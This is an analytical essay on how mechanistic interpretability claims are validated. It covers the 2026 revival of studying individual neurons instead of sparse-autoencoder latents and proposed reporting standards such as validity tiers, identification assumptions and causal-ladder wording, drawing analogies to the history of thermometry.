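*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) turns a definition into a test in another way, by stating axioms that a proposed interpretation must satisfy. One of its case studies is a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each input is a formula made up of conditions such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", and the network is trained to classify whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. The formulas had ten conditions and up to five variables, and the dataset contained a million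 satisfiable formulas and a million unsatisfiable ones.

The problem suits this purpose because people know several ways to solve it. With five variables, one can try all 32 assignments. One can also follow implications, since "x₁ or not x₂" means that if x₂ is true then x₁ must be, and look for a contradiction. Both methods give the same answer to every formula, so either description would satisfy axioms about answers alone. To choose between them, researchers need conditions on the intermediate steps, and checking those conditions requires a rule for reading assignments or implications off the activations. Researchers therefore have to choose f again, but they can test that choice more easily here than in ordinary language, because they can generate new formulas and calculate what each intermediate step should be.

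## The return to neurons as the unit of study

Researchers can avoid training a translation by studying the network's own neurons, where the field began. Anthropic moved away from neurons in 2023 because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things, like the image classifier's neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, that Anthropic's raters at the time scored neurons in a small language model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Latents from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) replaced neurons, but in 2026 several groups argued for returning to them.

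### Neurons and latents on the same task

Each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons, called an MLP, as well as its attention heads. The block adds this vector to the residual stream:

m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

Each h is the activation of one neuron, and each w is that neuron's fixed vector. An SAE's reconstruction has much the same form, but these vectors are already part of the network, so there is no second training run and no reconstruction error. Two laboratories studying the same model always get the same neurons, whereas their SAEs could differ if trained with different seeds. This consistency is not evidence that neurons are the right units, because any fixed part of the network would have it too.

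In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with latents in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", and measured how much higher it scored "are" than "is". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units by their effect on this difference. They kept the highest-ranked units as the circuit, replaced the others with their averages, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. They also removed only the circuit to see whether the difference disappeared.

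Earlier work had compared SAE latents with the coordinates of m, in which the contributions of all the neurons are already mixed together, and had favoured the SAEs. Arora and colleagues kept the test but changed two parts of the instrument. First, they read the h values instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The coordinates of m were arguably never neurons in Elhage and colleagues' sense, since the network's design does not treat them individually.

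The other change was in how each neuron's effect was estimated. The usual method moves an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence ("The parent") to its value on the other ("The parents") and averages the gradient along the way. The resulting estimate is noisy in deep models. Its replacement, RelP, replaces the network's non-linear steps with linear ones fixed for that sentence and calculates the gradient once. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and the gap between neurons and SAEs closed. The comparison seems fair, because Arora and colleagues also used RelP on the SAEs, where it helped slightly or not at all.

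Arora and colleagues then repeated a case study in which a model must work out which state a city is in before it can name the state's capital. Anthropic researchers had traced this intermediate step using methods closely related to SAEs. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that corresponded to the same step, and changed the model's answer by steering them.

Finding a small circuit does not show that each neuron in it has one meaning. A neuron with five unrelated functions could belong to the circuit because one of them concerns plurals.

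### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the claim about meaning. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in many current models can be strongly positive or strongly negative because the neuron multiplies two numbers. The two poles push the residual stream in opposite directions, so counting them separately is reasonable, but a neuron with a different job at each pole then counts as two successes. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only about 81% of neurons (0.9²) would have one main job at each pole.

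Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on judgement. One neuron is strongly active on the *Titanic* and weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines, so the result depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts. The audit tool also made some of this neuron's activations look unrelated when they came just before the word "boat", because it looked only at the preceding text.

The meaning of "one job" is also broad enough to cover a chain of associations. Cammarata thinks that neurons grow offshoots during training, as one neuron did when it went from detecting "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". A rater allowed to use any such chain could connect almost any two inputs. But researchers can test Cammarata's explanation by retraining the network and checking whether the neuron passes through the intermediate stages.

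The move from 1.7% to 90% therefore combines the effects of different networks, better tools and a different standard. Cammarata's work on the image classifier InceptionV1 partly separates these effects. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained it with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the main reason neurons are hard to interpret, the smaller versions should instead have combined unrelated things in one neuron.

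In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replaced "one job" with something closer to a measurement. For each neuron in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

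They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is the easy version of the test, as it was for the coffee latent. A harder test removed the neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is even better evidence because it goes beyond the data the descriptions came from.

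### What a neuron writes

Most earlier work judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead judged it by the vector w that it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automatic description of when it is active does not mention John, but its output has the same function in both settings.

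In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't include neurons that add one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, because they never add both together. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Changing a single fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

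| Work | Network | Instrument | Standard for a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Existing language model | Reads h instead of m, with a new estimate of effects | Affects the answer; no test of meaning |
| Cammarata | Newer language model and a retrained image classifier | Newer tools for inspecting neurons | One main job per sign, with related offshoots |
| Tigges and colleagues | Newer language model | Traces each neuron's connections | Few computational functions |
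| Shone and Dunlap | Existing language model | Reads the vector w | Rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once |

### Changing the network to suit the instrument

Researchers can also build a network that is easier to interpret. In 2025, Gao and colleagues introduced weight-sparse transformers, in which training keeps most of the weights at zero, so each neuron connects to few others. Arora and colleagues list this among the attempts to get around the apparent entanglement in ordinary neurons.

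A circuit found in a weight-sparse transformer shows how that model works, but it may be a poor guide to ordinary models, as de Luc's airless water was to ordinary water. Researchers therefore need to check whether an ordinary model does the task the same way. The improved InceptionV1 has the same limitation, though Cammarata also retrained the original design and found that even its least legible neurons had expanded to cover neighbouring concepts.

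### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues' other main result was that neurons are sparse. Their model is a mixture of experts, which divides many of its neurons into groups and uses a router to send each token to a few of those groups. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

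inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, but the number rose.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
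| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a single clear function, nobody could read through them all to understand one prediction. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons because they were explaining one choice between two verb forms.

According to the reply, the 92.2% also leaves out a group of always-on neurons. With that group included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. The router may also account for some of the apparent cleanness. Neurons in an expert look selective partly because they receive only tokens that the router has already sorted. In two other models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. Goodfire's model may differ, since its routing depends much less on the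 token's identity.

Other researchers doubted how much had changed, and the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes three of them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has worked extensively on SAEs, found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished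 designs.

### Correction or replacement

The return to neurons could be a case of epistemic iteration, like the correction of the air thermometer. Arora and colleagues used a benchmark and code that SAE researchers had written, and found that neurons matched the SAEs' results. The new work also traces part of the earlier failure to comparisons that used the wrong coordinates. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. At detecting harmful text, neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but generally better than keyword search.

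Cammarata's essay reads more like a case for replacement. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and then spent years studying approximations of networks they could have studied directly. But a replacement should also explain why SAEs worked as well as they did, including why many latents recur across training runs. Perhaps the recurring latents mostly copy single neurons or small groups of them. Researchers could check this by comparing the latents' directions with the vectors w.

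Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, SAEs might suit the residual stream, which has no neurons, while researchers could read the MLP neurons directly.

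The strongest objection to calling this iteration is that the meaning of "one job" has changed. Chang's principle of respect requires a new standard to agree with most of the old standard's results, and the neuron for "John" still fails the old test of having related inputs. It would help to score the new models by the 2023 rubric, the 2023 model by the new criteria, and SAE latents by both. If latents improved as much as neurons did under the new criteria, the criteria would just be easier to meet. For now, Arora and colleagues have the best claim to a correction, because they changed the instrument but kept the same test.

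Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise SAEs, has made decomposing models fully into interpretable components less of a priority. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this used to be the team's main aim, and that the team now concentrates more on research that could help with safety within 18 months.

### Whether the field has a paradigm

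Researchers often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a new field that has not yet agreed on its theories, methods and standards. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argues that the field inherited nearly all of these from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of artificial neural networks as models of the mind.

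Interpretability inherited from neuroscience the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in the same neurons. The methods are similar too. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for the stimuli that most excited a brain cell, and neuroscientists intervene on brains by cooling or burning parts of them. Even the idea of a worthwhile result carried over. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in the human brain, and interpretability researchers later reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network.

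Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves". The first studied neurons and ran into trouble with polysemanticity, which neuroscientists already knew as mixed selectivity. The second adopted superposition and SAEs, and by 2025 it was also in crisis. Sharkey thought a third wave might come from parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations and treats mechanisms, not features, as the basic units.

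In the comments, Adam Shai questioned whether that would be much of a change. Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's case for parameter decomposition, and it read almost as well. Shai also suspected that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" mostly mean that the field lacks a good paradigm. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what else they should call a field with no remotely satisfactory way to work on the parts that matter.

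Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition was an early idea and not yet a new wave, and that it should at least make words like "feature" less confusing. Sharkey also conceded that interpretability could well count as pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning, but doubted that the label should change what researchers do.

The dispute over the label is mostly about wording, but the inherited assumption matters for validation. Supporters of neurons and supporters of latents both assume that a network is made of units that each represent something, so their agreement on a result is weak evidence for that assumption. The neuron revival also doesn't fit neatly into a sequence of waves, because it combines the first wave's unit with methods from the second.

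## Proposed standards: define first, refine while measuring, or judge by use

Researchers who disagree about the units of a network might still agree on what a paper should report about them. In 2026 several groups proposed reporting standards. Most want researchers to state more in advance, such as what they are looking for, what result would count against it, or what they are assuming. Physicists, by contrast, compared thermometers long before they had a usable definition of temperature. Other interpretability researchers would skip the definitions and judge a tool by whether it helps people do something.

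### Five kinds of validity

The most detailed proposal is Mechanistic Validity, a website from May 2026 that grades claims about what parts of a network compute. It sorts the evidence for a claim into five types, and *Case Study*, its scorecard for the GPT-2 name circuit, grades each type separately.

| Type of validity | Question | Grade for the name circuit | A main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the thing claimed a coherent concept? | Partial | No tests on related tasks |
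| Measurement | Is the instrument trustworthy? | Partial | No error bars on the 87% |
| Internal | Do these parts carry out the computation? | Causally suggestive | Only one type of ablation |
| External | Does the claim hold beyond the tested conditions? | Weak | Only one model |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence support the story about the mechanism? | Strong | Other circuits may fit as well |

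The types depend on one another in roughly the order of the table. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* gives the example of an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.48, which looks like causal evidence, but random vectors score 0.44. Researchers therefore have to check the instrument before they draw causal conclusions from it. They have to write down what the construct is even earlier, before they choose any instruments. Otherwise "the name circuit" may just mean the heads identified by patching, and then patching cannot have identified the wrong ones. Gillies made the same objection to operational definitions.

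The site gives each claim one of five tiers: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated or validated. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, the weakest type of validity limits the tier, so extensive causal evidence cannot make up for an unreliable instrument. The name circuit is rated causally suggestive, close to mechanistically supported. This seems a better way to report on a circuit than a single percentage, because other researchers can see from it which experiment to do next.

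The grades are less reliable than the categories. *Case Study* describes a hypothetical test that disables three different circuits and measures four tasks each time. It cites only one of the twelve results from the literature, an 87% drop on the name task when the name circuit is disabled. But Wang and colleagues' 87% is what the circuit keeps when the other heads are disabled. A drop would be evidence that the circuit is necessary, while the retained 87% is evidence that it is sufficient, and the framework treats these as separate criteria. The scorecard also gives the circuit a pass for matching its evidence to the level of its claims, although according to a later table on the same page, there is no valid evidence for the algorithm.

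Another figure has an unclear origin. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* rates the agreement between patching and a method that inspects the weights as strong, with a Jaccard index of about 0.67, which it labels a project estimate. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* gives the same 0.67 in a hypothetical example. *Case Study* puts the figure at about 0.61 and notes that nobody has reported a systematic comparison.

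Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper has reached the top tier, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* places two results there: superposition in toy models and the small network that adds numbers on a clock face. *Verdict Tier 5* requires researchers to know what every component does, and demotes a claim if someone finds an uncharacterised component within its scope. That rule makes the addition network's place doubtful, because researchers have revised their account of how one of its layers multiplies two quantities.

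### What a causal claim assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, make a narrower request, that researchers state the identification assumptions behind their causal claims. They argue that validation is not identification. A validation metric, such as faithfulness, measures how well a description fits the network under the conditions tested. Identification means that the evidence, together with stated assumptions, supports one causal explanation over its rivals.

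They take the idea from economics. An economist might compare the wages of people who did and did not attend a training course. To attribute the difference to the course, the economist must assume, for example, that the two groups did not already differ in some unmeasured way. Stating the assumption lets critics see what to challenge, although the assumption may still be false.

Interpretability methods also rely on assumptions. If patching some attention heads changes the model's answer, those heads can affect it. To call them the mechanism, a researcher must also assume that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway and that no other pathway does the same job. Steering with a latent shows that its direction affects the output, but another dictionary might split the same effect among different latents.

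Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and what strategy supports it. A numbered section in the main text would list the assumptions and give, for each one, a test, an analysis of what happens if it is wrong, or a description of the result that would count against it. Authors would also explain how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

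Lin and Liu audited ten prominent papers to see how far current practice is from this standard. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None included a full test that could falsify an assumption, though three had a partial one. Five used a validation metric as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and another three did so in part. The two that kept them separate were critiques of existing methods.

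One person coded those ten papers. Two people independently coded the 30 papers in a second audit. The table shows how often they agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| What they coded | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the authors state assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
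| Whether there is a falsifying test | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether a metric stands in for assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

Lin and Liu found that a metric stood in for assumptions in 19 or 26 of 30 papers, depending on how they settled disagreements between coders. A further re-coding agreed even less with the stricter count, with a kappa of 0.25 on that question and 0.08 on whether the authors state assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these counts depend on the coding rules, and they put more weight on the finding, shared by every coder, that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders saw only the abstracts and details such as the title and venue, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text. The ten-paper audit is better evidence because it included a search of the main texts, although Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand.

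Lin and Liu also wrongly claim that Wang and colleagues never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues' backup heads and completeness test both concern such pathways. The mistake arguably helps Lin and Liu's case, because a numbered list of assumptions would have made that work hard to miss.

Lin and Liu accept that authors could avoid the whole procedure by dropping causal words. A paper that claims only to describe a network needs less evidence. Lin and Liu also worry that authors would paste in standard paragraphs, and they want reviewers to distinguish these from real tests.

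### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues focus on how claims are worded. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. These match their three readings of "Does this layer handle refusal?", which concern what predicts refusal, what changes it, and what would have changed it for one particular prompt. By their rule, a claim should not be on a higher rung than its evidence.

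They applied the ladder to 186 claims from 50 papers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned each claim one rung for its method and one for its wording. Probing counts as the first rung and patching as the second. Wording such as "encodes" or "the circuit" counts as the third. By this measure, the wording ranked higher than the method in 53.5% of claims. The average rate was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied papers.

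When Joshi and colleagues ran the same model again through an automated pipeline, the figure was 41.9%. Regnault would have rejected a thermometer this inconsistent. Seven language models also agreed only moderately on which rung a claim's wording belonged to, and their agreement fell below the level Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The strict coding rules also treat "may encode" the same as "encodes", and count "the circuit" as a claim that there is only one, even if the authors just mean the circuit they have described.

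Joshi and colleagues therefore present the result as the share of claims that readers could take too strongly, not as the share of findings that are unreliable. That reading is fair, because several groups had independently replicated the findings of one paper whose wording was stronger than its method justified.

The proposed standards do not yet use terms such as "necessary" and "sufficient" in the same way. *Case Studies* says that most circuit papers show that a circuit is necessary but not that it is sufficient. Joshi and colleagues say nearly the opposite, that patching shows sufficiency and that necessity requires evidence from the third rung. *Mechanistic Validity* calls a circuit sufficient if it can do the task alone, while Joshi and colleagues call a set of components sufficient if changing it is enough to change the output. A paper could therefore meet one standard and fail the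 other with the same experiment.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a process for developing a standard rather than fixing one now. Its main example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that each account was partly right, and that the two couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

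Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that do not fit into papers. Researchers would also debate guidelines there, such as running every method on a random baseline, and could revise them at any time. Software would trace which claims depend on which assumptions and warn readers when an assumption turns out to be false. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal, and do not want passing them to be treated as proof of quality. The plan depends on many people doing work that currently earns little credit, and Lan and colleagues have not yet tested whether researchers would take part.

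### Whether the rule would have stopped Regnault

Regnault published his comparisons in 1847, a year before Thomson's first definition of absolute temperature and seven years before the one that replaced it. Taken literally, the rule to define first would have required him to wait for a definition before choosing his instruments, or to take one from caloric theory, which physicists later abandoned. Waiting would not have helped much, because Thomson and Joule needed ordinary thermometers to connect the new definition to real measurements.

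*Construct Validity* asks researchers to name a metric, a threshold and a dataset in advance, so that a particular result would count against their claim. This is a weaker standard than defining the concept first. Regnault could have announced, for example, that a type of thermometer fails if two instruments of that type ever differ by more than half a degree between 0 and 350 degrees. Mercury thermometers would have failed and air thermometers would have passed. This test assumes only that an object has one temperature at a time, which Regnault could accept without knowing what temperature was. The axioms in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* similarly limit what can count as an interpretation without supplying one.

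Other parts of Mechanistic Validity also leave room for refinement. The *Philosophy of Science* part says that a construct becomes valid by surviving tests, not by being defined once. *Design Principles* treats disagreement between instruments as a result in itself, which may show that the construct needs a clearer definition. Under *Verdicts*, evidence can also dissolve a construct, as it might if researchers found that they could not separate a "bias circuit" from the model's ordinary knowledge about gender. This approach is close to epistemic iteration, but it also requires researchers to write down the current definition at each stage.

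The strict rule would also reject too much. *Philosophy of Science* keeps a circuit in the lowest tier unless its discoverers stated in advance what would disconfirm it, however good the other evidence is. According to *Construct Validity*, no known published circuit paper has stated such a condition numerically. If the site applied the rule consistently, every published circuit would be in the lowest tier, including induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence and which *Case Studies* places in the second-highest tier. The site was probably right not to apply the rule, because the lack of a threshold stated in advance does not make a finding weak when many groups have replicated it.

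A provisional definition can satisfy both sides if test results can count against it. Suppose a researcher defines a "refusal direction", for one study, as a direction whose removal cuts the refusal rate on harmful requests below 10% on new prompts and changes general-knowledge scores by less than two points. A direction meets both criteria, but removing it also stops the model from saying that it cannot open attachments. The researcher could then redefine it as a direction for declining requests of any kind, state what results would count against the new definition, and test it on fresh prompts.

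The researcher has a clear target at each step, as people who want definitions first ask, and can still learn that the target was wrong. The prompts must be fresh each time, as Cronbach and Meehl required of anyone who revised a test or theory. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a similar safeguard, in which researchers fix a prediction before generating the test data and then test it blind on models they did not use to develop it.

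A failure condition needs a numerical threshold higher than the score the instrument gets when its target is absent. *Construct Validity* lists as valid the condition that a claim fails if interchange intervention accuracy on new data is below 0.10. The random vectors in the site's own warning example scored 0.44, so they would easily pass.

The two sides could still disagree about when to give up. A researcher who redefines "refusal direction" after every failure never has to admit that no such direction exists. Chang's test of progress can help here, since it requires successive corrections to get smaller. If the fifth definition differs from the fourth as much as the second did from the first, the researcher has little reason to think the definitions are converging.

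### Judging a tool by what people can do with it

Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 for a more pragmatic approach, which Joshi and colleagues discuss. Researchers would choose practical tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, such as making AI safer, and judge their methods by the results, without needing to agree on what a feature is. For example, a method that makes a model more polite than other methods do has succeeded, whether or not the model contains a feature for politeness.

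Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have often done poorly in comparisons of this kind. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering a model towards a concept and for detecting a concept in text. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any other method tested. For detection, simple methods did best, such as taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

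In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs where they expected SAEs to help most. They trained probes on few examples, unbalanced classes or mislabelled data, or tested them on data that differed from the training data. Probes on SAE latents outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding these probes to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

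Newer results are mixed, including Shone and Dunlap's comparisons of neurons with trained methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and using circuits, compares choices guided by circuits with matched conventional ones. In its case studies, circuits make a difference in some settings but not in others. Its designers do not treat the results as a general ranking of methods.

An instrument can measure correctly and still lose such a comparison. Prompting beats steering although it measures nothing inside the model. A classifier trained on thousands of sarcasm examples might also beat a latent that perfectly tracks the model's concept of sarcasm, if the model is bad at recognising sarcasm. Even an artificial SAE with the true features ranked below several trained SAEs on one SAEBench test.

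A tool can also be useful when the account behind it is wrong, as the air thermometer was despite Laplace's mistaken argument for it. *Case Studies* gives the example of ROME, a method that edits a model's weights to change a fact. The edits can work, but their success is weak evidence that the model stored the fact where ROME edited. Similarly, Korznikov and colleagues' mostly random dictionary edited facts as well as a fully trained SAE.

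Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task is evidence about other settings only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. Model edits can revert when someone paraphrases the question, and probes can fail when the data change. Researchers who know which assumption a method relies on can check that assumption before deployment and predict what will go wrong if it is false. Lan and colleagues add that someone still has to define "steering well" and choose a benchmark that represents real use, so judging tools by their usefulness also requires measurement.

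These are good reasons for caution, but they do not show that every useful tool needs a theory of what it measures. A company that wants a probe to flag rude messages can label a sample of its customers' messages, test the probe on them, and repeat the test every month. A theoretical guarantee would also rest on assumptions that might fail in use, and Joshi and colleagues concede that guarantees about individual cases are exceptionally difficult to get.

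The pragmatic approach works less well when nobody can check the results, as when a lie detector is used on statements that nobody can label. To trust the detector on those statements, people need reason to believe that it is measuring the same internal state as it did in the cases they could check.
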